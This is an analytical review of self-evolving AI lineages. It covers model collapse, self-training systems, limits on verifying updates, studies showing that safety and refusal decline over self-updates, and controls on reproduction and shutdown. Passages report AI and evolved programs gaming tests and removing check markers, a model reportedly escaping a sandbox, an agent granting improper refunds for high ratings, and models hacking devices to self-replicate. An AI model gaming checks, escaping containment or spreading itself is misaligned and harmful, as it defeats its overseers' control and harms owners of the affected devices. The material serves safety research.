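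Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough in the long run. But once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly than with real data alone, and the delay can grow without limit as the real share approaches zero. This slowdown may partly explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed proportions of real data are not enough. Even if the estimate eventually converges, a lineage can lose something important within the next ten rounds.

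Simple counts can also miss the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models on a mixture of fresh real pictures and generated ones, some of which they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The count stayed high because other images had changed enough for the classifier to label them as bags. Measures of novelty or diversity that count categories could miss similar losses.

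Preserving a distribution is a different goal from adding to it. A lineage that trained on plenty of real data could avoid collapse indefinitely without ever producing anything its ancestors could not.

### Models that write their own training data and tasks

With unlimited data and perfect learning, training a model on its own unfiltered output would not change it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this result to distinguish self-training from self-improvement, which requires something that makes some outputs count for more than others. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model of text that later writers learn from. In his model, unfiltered reuse gradually removes rare forms, whereas selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can maintain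 a richer structure.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that uses test results for selection. A model writes "self-edits", which are training texts and sometimes training settings for its own use. Software fine-tunes the model on them and tests the result on a task. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that led to better results. Accuracy on questions about passages that the model could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own training texts also worked better than texts from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

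SEAL's outside signal is therefore a set of questions with known answers. The model can write almost any text, but the questions determine which texts count as improvements. Most of the updating process is also fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the harness. In practice, both systems limit self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure uses to update the weights.

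*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the fixed questions with tasks that the model invents. Each task is built around a short program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. Before a task enters the collection, software runs the proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. This run also supplies the correct output. The outside signal therefore comes from a Python interpreter, not from the model's own evaluation of its work.

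The "zero" in the name refers to the amount of additional training data. The system starts from a pre-trained model, so it still relies on a great deal of human writing.

Among these systems, Absolute Zero comes closest to sustaining its own progress, because a model that has mastered one set of tasks can propose others. But the interpreter checks only whether answers are correct, not whether tasks are new or worth solving, so the model could keep inventing minor variations of familiar exercises. Gains on existing benchmarks would not show whether this had happened.

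*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that filtering a model's output with an imperfect checker moves the collapse instead of preventing it, because over many rounds the model converges on whatever the checker accepts, including its errors. An interpreter is a good checker for short programs, but essays, research ideas and plans have no equivalent. If another copy of the model does the checking, the data, the goals and the evaluation all come from inside the loop, and errors that the copies share can go unnoticed.

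### Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy

The remaining method in Hintze's comparison is the most plausible for a capable model, but Hintze did not test it. A parent would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a set of texts that the child also inherits. Mutations would be changes to those texts. The child would start with everything its parent had learned and would need only one fine-tuning run instead of full training.

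The method could avoid some of the earlier failures. A small change to a training text would rarely be fatal, whereas a small change to a program often is. The texts could also carry new information from outside, such as the results of experiments. Hintze calls the process Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

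Researchers have already built several parts of a system in which models train their own successors. SEAL's models write their own fine-tuning data, and other groups have evolved populations of models by merging and mutating weights, or by varying small trained additions to a frozen model. Hintze knows of no system in which a set of training texts is itself inherited, varied and selected.

Such a lineage could still stop evolving. A child that skipped the fine-tuning would be an exact copy of a parent that already worked, and it would take less compute to make. Selection for reliable reproduction would favour such copies unless the environment changed often enough to reward new abilities, or outside software required the fine-tuning. Repeated fine-tuning on the lineage's own text could also gradually erase rare knowledge, as in model collapse. Only an experiment over many generations could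 distinguish these outcomes from continuing evolution.

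## Evaluating a lineage that keeps changing

A test result for one AI agent also holds for an exact copy running under the same conditions. Once the copy rewrites its harness or trains a successor, the result is evidence about the new version only if the change preserved whatever the agent needed to pass. For example, a result showing that an agent refuses to write malware probably remains valid after an update to its file search, but may be worthless after an update to the instructions that lead it to refuse.

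Even in a practically unlimited medium, testers can evaluate programs reliably without testing every possible one. Suppose they want a program's score on randomly drawn test cases to be within 5 percentage points of its true success rate, with 99% probability. For one program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives about 1,060 cases. For all 10^2408 possible 1,000-byte programs at once, it gives about 1.1 million, because the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the length of the programs rather than to the number of programs. Evolution could then search the whole space using those cases and would be very unlikely to find a program whose score was more than 5 points too high.

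This works only if programs have a maximum length and the test cases resemble what the programs will meet later. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves more generally that statistical guarantees that hold for any source of data survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models an agent can turn itself into. Capacity here means roughly how many different patterns a model can fit. Such a limit can still leave a practically unlimited number of possible individuals.

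### Limits on predicting adaptation

Testing each generation would be less important if someone could predict what a lineage will become. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) studied whether an algorithm could predict when an evolving system will be adapted to its environment. They assume that the system is deterministic, that a computer could calculate each step, and that the system has infinitely many possible states. A state M counts as adapted to an environment E if

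K(E | M) ≤ ε,

where K(E | M) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of E from M, and ε is a chosen limit. Their example is an organism whose genes, read by fixed rules, give the location of food.

The argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. For any program, one can construct a system that stays in an irrelevant state while the program runs and switches to a full description of the environment when it stops. The system becomes adapted only if the program stops, so an algorithm that could predict adaptation in every system would solve the halting problem.

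The paper's main theorem concerns "strong open-ended evolution", in which complexity keeps rising and never falls back much. The paper uses three measures of complexity, all of which assign low values to random strings. If a system with strong open-ended evolution is adapted at infinitely many times, no algorithm can list those times, or even an infinite subset of them. If an algorithm could calculate the i-th time, that algorithm and the number i would be enough to reconstruct the system's state at that time. Infinitely many values of i are random and add no structure, so the system would keep returning to states of low complexity.

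Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds for other suitable measures of complexity. Real computers also have finitely many states, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The paper's one example of strong open-ended evolution is a system that no computer could run, because each step requires solving the halting problem. There may be no runnable example, because a computer that could run such a system could also try every short program on each state, for longer and longer, and so list the adaptation times one by one, which the theorem rules out.

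López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) looked for related behaviour in finite systems, in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*. A random Boolean network is a set of switches whose next settings depend on the current settings of other, randomly chosen switches. At each level of connectivity, the researchers simulated 1,000 networks of 100 switches for a million steps and scored each one by

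Ω = (d₁k₁ + d₂k₂ + …)/T²,

where T is the number of steps, k is the length of each repeating cycle the network entered, and d is how long it stayed there. A network that spends the whole run in one cycle of length 3 scores 3/T, or almost zero. A network that never repeats also scores zero.

Ordinary networks scored close to zero, and random changes to the rules helped little. Occasionally swapping one whole set of rules for another produced the highest scores in sparsely connected networks whose switches all updated together, but scores were almost zero when the connections were uneven and the updates came in random order. López-Díaz and colleagues describe the more successful mechanisms as close to undecidability. But a network of 100 switches has only 2^100 states, so its long-term behaviour is decidable in principle. The networks also do not reproduce or compete. The experiments show that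 the way rules change affects how many patterns appear, but they do not test the theorem.

### Admitting only changes that someone can check

Developers may be able to test a particular individual even when no test can work for every possible one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to check that a simple loop limited to 100 rounds will stop. Developers can likewise restrict a lineage to changes they know how to check.

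Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate for screening proposed updates can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, there is a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate does not remove the problem. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

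A gate can still avoid one of the two kinds of error. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof that each change will help, accepts no bad updates if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Testing every candidate in a limited set, with a time limit for each test, reliably finds any improvement among them, but only an improvement in the score measured within the time limit.

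Moser and colleagues show how a timed score can mislead even without any deliberate attempt to exploit it. A program might solve all ten of its tasks but too slowly for the time limit, giving it a timed score of 0 and a true score of 10. If an update makes it solve one task within the limit but stop solving another, its timed score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 9. The gate accepts the update because the timed score rose. After five such updates, both scores are 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

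### When selection finds the gap in a test

In other cases, selection favours organisms that pass the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to tolerate mutations, so he tried to block every mutation that made them replicate faster. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

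Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test, then replicated faster in the normal environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. Organisms then evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It would pass ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 attempts, but an organism that performed the tasks 7% of the time would pass all ten almost half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

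The organisms did not need to understand the test, because selection kept the variants that passed. The same collection describes an evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and its competitors all received perfect scores. In a more recent case, a Darwin Gödel Machine variant removed the markers used to check it.

### Self-evolving agents that lost safety behaviour

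A lineage can also lose a property because nothing selects for it, as Hintze's replicators lost parts of their story. Several research groups have found that AI agents become less safe as they learn from their own experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents memories of only harmless tasks. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports on self-training in three model families. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, compared agents that had updated themselves with otherwise identical agents that could not update themselves.

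| Study | What changed | Measure | Before or without updates | After updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Strategies saved from three rounds of coding tasks | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | Refusal of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o's memory of harmless web tasks | Success rate of harmful browser requests | 37% | 50% |
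| *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* | Weights, over 500 steps | Refusal of harmful requests | 96–99% | About 70–75% |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | Unsafe behaviour across all candidate tests | 24% | 32% |

Zhao and colleagues found the same direction of change in all seven models they tested, on all three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the memories with instructions of equal length. Harmful requests to GPT-4o then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 51% with memories in the same experiment, so the content of the memories was responsible. Most of the memories recorded how to carry out a task, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

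The workflow result also has an ordinary explanation. The optimised workflow generated three answers and picked the best. When a request was harmful, it sometimes picked the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

How quickly safety declines affects how often evaluators need to test. When Shao and colleagues trained models with the Absolute Zero method and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent stayed safe until its safety collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, but it shows that a test at round 50 could give no warning.

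Das and colleagues have the best controls. In their final set of 720 safety tests, the evolved agents failed 316. The controls failed none, partly because the researchers had searched for tests that the controls would pass. Across all 3,435 candidate tests the search produced, the evolved agents failed 1,105 and the controls 833. This smaller difference is more credible, although these candidates also came from a search for failures. In the final set, the evolved agents completed 47% of the tasks and the controls 36%, so the evolved agents would have scored higher on a benchmark that measured only usefulness.

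A flaw can also exist before it affects behaviour. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) exposed 21 combinations of agent and learning method to some malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. A test of behaviour in the new session would therefore have missed the unsafe skills stored by the other six.

Simple fixes helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Most of these experiments followed single agents, not populations of competing variants. They are good evidence that safety can decline over repeated updates but do not show how competition between lineages would affect the decline.

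### States, updates, trajectories and lineages

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose a framework for tracking such losses. An agent's state, S_t, includes its weights, its stored memories, skills, tools and workflows, and the hardware and basic software it runs on. One round of self-improvement has three steps:

- D_t ~ Q(· | S_t, X_t). An updater uses the current state and recent experience, X_t, to generate a set of candidate changes, D_t.
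- Δ_t ~ Select(D_t). An evaluator guides the choice of one change, Δ_t.
- S_{t+1} = F(S_t, Δ_t). Applying that change produces the next state.

The symbol ~ means that the outcome can be random. Separating the steps helps researchers find where a risk comes from. Suppose an updater proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random would average 20%, so if the evaluator always picks the second, selection alone adds 10 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this only if they keep and test the rejected candidates.

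Gong and colleagues recommend measuring safety at four levels. The last column of the table gives an illustrative failure for each.

| Level | What evaluators measure | A failure that the other levels could miss |
|---|---|---|
| State | The risk from one version | A flaw that was present from the start, so no comparison between versions shows a change |
| Accepted update | The difference in risk between consecutive versions | A jump from 1% to 4% when every version below 5% passes |
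| Trajectory | Risk over many updates, including delayed failures and failures that return after repair | Fifty increases of 0.1 percentage points, each too small to detect |
| Lineage | Risk in successors and in anything derived from the agent's data or tools | An unsafe skill that developers delete from an agent after a descendant has copied it |

The trajectory example shows why keeping old versions is useful. By common statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), distinguishing a risk of 1% from one of 1.1% takes about 160,000 tests of each version. After 50 increases of that size, the risk is 6%, and distinguishing it from the original 1% takes only about 200 tests of each version. Ofria's final solution also relied on comparison with ancestors.

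Such comparisons need a fixed test. If the evaluator changes along with the agent, a better score could come from a change in either one. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring saved versions with both the old and the new evaluator to separate the two effects. A fixed test can miss new kinds of failure, however, so researchers also have to add tests and run them on saved ancestors. Otherwise they may attribute an older flaw to a recent update.

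Much of the framework is a proposal without data, and Gong and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Tests of single states are routine, and other researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured trajectories by testing repeatedly, and SEABench's paired agents resemble a comparison that Gong and colleagues recommend between an updating agent and a frozen one. But these studies do not measure how selection affects risk, or how many descendants inherit a flaw and for how many generations. They also do not establish whether updates that are safe individually remain safe in combination.

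### A property kept with probability 0.99

Suppose each accepted update preserves a safety property with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a lost property never returns. The probability that the property survives 100 updates is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This probability is about 50% after 69 updates and below 1% after 500.

Retesting and rollback can greatly improve these odds. If a test after every update catches 90% of losses, and developers restore the previous version whenever it catches one, the chance of an undetected loss falls from 1% to 0.1% per update. The property then survives 100 updates with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

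Developers could also test less often. With a perfect test after every ten updates, about 90% of the groups of ten would pass, and developers would discard the rest. Getting 100 accepted updates would take about 111 attempts, and the final version would have the property. But in about one group in ten, the agent would run without the property until the test. Rolling back the agent would not undo what it did during that time or remove the flaw from any copies it had made.

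The independence assumption can fail if, for example, losses share a cause, such as a weakness in the base model. Suppose one base model in ten is fragile and loses the property with probability 9.1% per update, while the others lose it with probability 0.1%. The average risk for a first update is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 updates is now about 81%. However, lineages with the same base model tend to fail together. If ten lineages are independent and each has a constant 1% risk per update, the chance that all of them lose the property within 100 updates is about 1%. If all ten share one randomly chosen base model, it is about 10%.

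Selection can also increase the risk over time if changes that weaken the property improve the score. If the risk per update is 1% for the first 50 updates and 3% for the next 50, the property has a 13% chance of surviving all 100, compared with 37% if the risk stays at 1%.

A test's errors may also be correlated. If the test always misses a certain kind of loss, rerunning it does not help, and selection may favour the variants it misses, as happened in Ofria's experiment. If the test eventually caught nothing, retesting would no longer help at all.

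Updates can also interact. One update might let an agent keep customers' details in its notes, and another might let it publish its notes. Each could be safe alone, but together they would leak private information. A probability assigned to each update separately would not capture this interaction.

Even if the updates are independent, any constant risk of loss per update eventually brings the property's chance of survival close to zero. The property has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the risks shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite. For example, if the risk at update n is 0.01/n², the property has about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

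Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how much such strictness would limit the number of safe updates accepted. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features that a gate measures, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. In one example, the gate reviews a million proposed updates, and its chances of accepting an unsafe update add up to 1 over all of them. It could then accept at most about 87 safe updates. A gate that accepted only updates it could prove safe might accept about 500,000.

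Scrivens tried a gate of the second kind on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate calculated how far the weights could move without the model leaving a defined safe region, and accepted only updates within that distance. It accepted about 35% of the safe updates and no unsafe ones, though its safety guarantee depended on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes in its weights. The method also requires a mathematical definition of unsafe behaviour. These definitions exist for some physical limits, such as how fast a robot arm may move, but not for most of what people want from a language model.

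## Constraining and shutting down an evolving population

A population with a practically unlimited medium could still be controlled by limiting its reproduction. A design limit restricts which individuals are possible. Barricelli's Tac Tix players had a strict design limit, because their sixteen numbers could encode only moves in that game. A reproduction limit restricts which individuals get copied and how much computing power the copies receive. Taylor's requirement removes the design limit but does not specify who supplies the computers.

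### Keeping one limit while lifting the other

Either limit can exist without the other:

| | An operator controls reproduction | Nobody controls reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible designs | Barricelli's Tac Tix players | An ordinary computer worm |
| Practically unlimited designs | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Wild organisms |

Strictly limiting a program's design does not ensure control over it. An ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, has a single design but can be very hard to remove. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can become almost any Python program, but each exists only because the operator's software stored and ran it. Hintze's sandbox likewise confines every organism to its own directory, whatever its genome encodes.

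A cap on reproduction works the same way however many designs are possible. If an operator starts at most 1,000 agents a day, no more than about 3.65 million will have run after ten years, even if the medium allows 10^2408 programs. The operator can enforce the cap without understanding the agents. No algorithm can predict what every program will do, but a scheduler, the software that assigns work to processors, can count the processors in use without examining what runs on them.

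Agents are harder to count than processors, because an agent may be able to run a second agent inside its own process. A cap on the number of agents would miss the second one. A cap on total processor time and memory would still hold, because the two agents would have to share one allotment. Limiting resources is therefore the most robust way to limit reproduction. It restricts the size of a population but not what its agents do, so a single agent could still do harm within its allotment.

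A fixed cap on population size might also end the novelty that an unlimited medium makes possible. In Channon's experiments with Geb, each gain in complexity needed a much larger world. If AI populations behave similarly, a population of fixed size will eventually stop producing more complex forms. Its operator would then have to keep deciding whether to raise the cap, probably under pressure from people who want the new forms.

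### Interactions that reach the controls

Taylor's requirement covers interactions as well as individuals, and an agent might interact with the system that limits it. The requirement can be met without such interactions, because a practically unlimited set can still exclude them. For example, Go allows more games than anyone could ever play, but no legal move switches off the computer that runs the game.

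Taylor wants organisms to find new ways of sensing and acting, which makes them hard to constrain because an operator can block only the interactions she has thought of. Agents that write and run ordinary code interact with real files, processors and networks, which have many properties that nobody chose for the experiment. Opening a simulation to the internet, as Taylor suggested, would also bring the agents closer to other people's computers.

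Selection has already produced agents that defeat controls experimenters left accessible to them, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's check for invented tool calls. More capable models can also break out of containment. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* recounts Anthropic's report that a preview version of its Mythos model escaped a sandbox during tests and gained access to the internet.

A variant that obtained extra processor time could leave more descendants, so selection would favour it even if no agent intended to escape. A large population also makes rare successes likely. If each new variant had a one-in-a-million chance of getting around a cap, a million variants would have a 63% chance of including at least one that did.

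People are also part of the population's environment. A useful variant can get more copies without breaching any constraint if its operator decides to run more. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, points out that organisations have an incentive to deploy more agents whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

A limit on reproduction can therefore hold while the limit on designs is lifted, but only if the controls on reproduction stay outside the medium. The organisms would then be only partly embedded, but they could still evolve in every respect except how they reproduce. Whether the controls are out of their reach depends on the particular system and cannot be determined by counting its possible designs.

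### What control costs

In their 2020 paper *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described the general problem as a tension between control and creativity. They asked whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably.

Control conflicts most with open-ended evolution when it restricts designs. Scrivens's gate for GPT-2, for example, rejected about 65% of the safe updates. If a lineage may contain only designs that someone can prove safe, its effective medium is limited to those designs, however many others the programming language allows.

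Controlling reproduction may limit evolution less than other constraints do, and can even help it. Cicala's populations solved more of the hard polynomials when the system copied the programs, though by less varied routes. The networks of Pedersen and colleagues kept varying because they could not control part of their own mutation process.

The most detailed proposal for a reproduction limit concerns physical robots. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) note that engineers who evolve robots design the process that produces them instead of the robots themselves, so safeguards have to apply to that process. They worry, for instance, that robots could multiply until they use up local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing an assigned task, such as cutting up car tyres to get rubber.

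One proposed safeguard is to let robots reproduce only at a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, cap the number built each day and test new ones before release. A kill switch could halt reproduction, though it would not stop robots that had already left the facility.

Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to find ways around such safeguards. Robots might stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them. Much less plausibly, they might find a way to reproduce elsewhere, a danger that people could reduce by controlling the supply of an ingredient every robot needs. Eiben and colleagues also advise against relying on values built into the first robots, because later generations may not have them. People would need to check new robots and keep revising the safeguards.

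This proposal is harder to apply to software, because a file is much easier to copy than a robot factory. If an agent reaches its base model through a company's servers, the model is the closest equivalent to a controlled ingredient. The company can cut off access, which stops every copy of the harness that can't switch to another model. If the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, only access to computers is left to control.

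Eiben and colleagues also mention that a population could escape shutdown because people's emotions or moral judgements make them unwilling to use a working kill switch. The maker of a successful open-ended population might find it too interesting to switch off.

According to Cadotte's summary, a 2026 paper on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry covers a range from breeding under human control to populations that evolve autonomously. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are close to the breeding end, because outside software chooses the parents and supplies the computers. The size of the medium does not determine where a system falls in this range, since bred and wild populations can have the same genes.

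Müller and his co-authors also connect evolvable AI with major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular bodies. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought these transitions could easily not have happened, which is a reason not to treat autonomous AI evolution as inevitable. The analogy also suggests a form of control, because most cells in an animal's body divide only when other parts of the body allow it. Cadotte uses multicellular organisms as a model for controlling AI reproduction, and cancer as an example of what happens when control fails.

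*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth et al., 2025) argues that open-ended AI brings neglected risks because its dynamic, self-propagating nature makes it hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control. The argument applies strongly to changing behaviour, since earlier experiments found that safety can decline over repeated updates. Self-propagation is less essential, because a system can keep producing new designs on a fixed set of computers, so developers could pursue open-endedness without giving agents the ability to spread to others.

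### Growth that separate checks miss

An operator who controls reproduction can still limit the wrong quantity. Cadotte proves that a population as a whole can exceed a safety limit even when all checks on individual agents, lineages or rules succeed. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 authorised agents. In each generation, 1% of them create one unauthorised copy each, and each unauthorised copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors before monitoring removes it. Each unauthorised lineage soon dies out, and the total settles at about 20 copies. But if the authorised population doubles every generation, there will be about 6,800 unauthorised copies after ten generations, even though monitoring works as well as before. The operator has to limit how often new unauthorised lineages start as well as how long they last.

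Testing lineages separately can also mislead because lineages that shrink alone may grow together. Suppose two lineages each shrink by half per generation when alone. When they run together, each agent also helps the other lineage produce 0.8 extra agents, perhaps because one lineage is good at finding computers and the other at setting them up. If both start with 100 agents, each has 130 in the next generation, 50 from its own reproduction and 80 from the other's help, and keeps growing by 30% per generation.

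Alternating between two safe rules can also produce growth. Under the first rule, each type-A agent leaves two type-B agents, and type B cannot reproduce. Under the second, each type-B agent leaves two type-A agents, and type A cannot reproduce. Either rule alone ends the population within two generations. If the operator starts with only type-A agents under the first rule and switches rules every generation, the population doubles each time.

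Finally, selection can raise the average risk without changing any agent. Suppose one variant makes unauthorised copies at a rate of 0.1% and another at 2%, and the operator has certified that the average will stay below 1%. If the riskier variant starts as 1% of the population but reproduces 20% faster, the average exceeds the limit after about 25 generations.

Cadotte also derives guarantees that cover populations whose members change during a run. These guarantees depend on assumptions about how often agents reproduce, how likely each reproduction is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. An operator might know these quantities for a closed system but would have to estimate them for agents on other people's computers. Controlling reproduction also does not guarantee good outcomes, because authorised agents can harm people too.

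### Tests of self-replication

A reproduction limit matters less if agents can supply their own computers. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides the ability to self-replicate into obtaining resources, copying model weights out of the system that stores them, starting a replica on new computers and keeping it running. It tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families, but on the hardest versions of only nine. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up replicas that would keep running.

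These results are now outdated. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reported that, in controlled tests, language models could break into other computers and copy themselves without human help.

Anthropic researchers studied whether an AI model could spread without a data centre, using cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They split a model with 26 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

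In the main spreading test, a worm started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and had to reach the others and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

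In these trials, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters on each machine rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters and presumably ran on other hardware. If so, anyone who controlled that hardware could have stopped the spread. The trials also fall outside the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which requires an agent to replicate its own weights.

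The tests made other parts of the task easy too. Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, reports that the researchers called the break-in stage of one test "trivial" and the result an "upper bound on real-world success". In another test, involving two connected networks, the researchers handled both the break-in and the model setup themselves. They acknowledge that a complete rogue replicator is still theoretical.

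Critics think these simplifications undermine the headline. Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a software company, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Marco Figueroa, a cybersecurity researcher, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear.

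Kurtzer's points are good reasons not to use the results to estimate how far a worm would get against secured devices. The instruction to spread matters less, because people might release such a worm deliberately. But it means the trials provide no evidence about whether an agent would start replicating on its own.

Size is another obstacle. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving the hundreds of gigabytes needed for a large model would create noticeable network traffic, and that the largest models need too many resources to spread this way. Small models mostly avoid this problem but have not completed the whole replication process. The main question is whether one model can be both small enough to fit on poorly secured devices and capable enough to spread without help from a larger one.

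Zhou and Freeman also tested whether experience could pass between copies. When small models left notes for later ones, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. The later models inherited useful information even though the weights did not change. Cadotte points out that evidence of autonomous Darwinian evolution would also have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. The rise in success shows that notes can help with a step that replication requires, but not that lineages with different notes compete.

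### Stopping a hosted population and a dispersed one

A hosted population runs on computers that one operator controls. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A population that doubled every two days would grow by only about 0.014% in that time. Noticing a problem and giving the order would probably take longer. Halting output does not undo what the agents have already done or stop copies on other computers.

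A dispersed population runs on many computers with different owners, so there is no single place to stop it. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Assume that it is two days. Without removal, the number of copies then grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each day. If defenders remove a fraction f of the copies daily, the number after one day is

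N′ = √2 × (1 − f) × N.

The population shrinks only if √2 × (1 − f) is less than 1, so defenders have to remove more than about 29% of all copies every day, a total that includes copies they have not yet found. If they removed 30% a day, a population of one million would take nearly four years to fall to one copy, compared with about 40 days at 50%.

A large one-off removal reduces the population only temporarily. Suppose the population doubles every two days, and defenders eliminate 99.9% of a million copies and then stop. The remaining 1,000 would grow back to about a million in 20 days. A single survivor would grow to 1,024 copies in the same time.

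The calculation depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Daily removal needed | Time for one copy to become about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 50% | 10 days |
| 2 days | more than 29% | 20 days |
| 4 days | more than 16% | 40 days |
| 7 days | more than 9% | 70 days |

Securing devices can slow the population's growth, which gives defenders more time. If the supply of vulnerable machines limits growth, securing half of them might lengthen the doubling time from two days to four. Defenders would then need to remove 16% of copies a day, rather than 29%, to keep the population from growing. Cleaning a device without securing it is less useful because another copy can infect it.

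The same threshold can be expressed as a reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. The population declines if this number is below 1. If copies reproduce at a constant rate and would double every two days without removals, the population declines only if the average copy lasts less than about 2.9 days.

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, because the population runs out of suitable devices. 华尔街见闻's account uses the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. If each copy of a model needed 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. A population that started with one copy and doubled every two days would reach that number in about 34 days. Real growth would probably slow well before then as free devices became harder to find.

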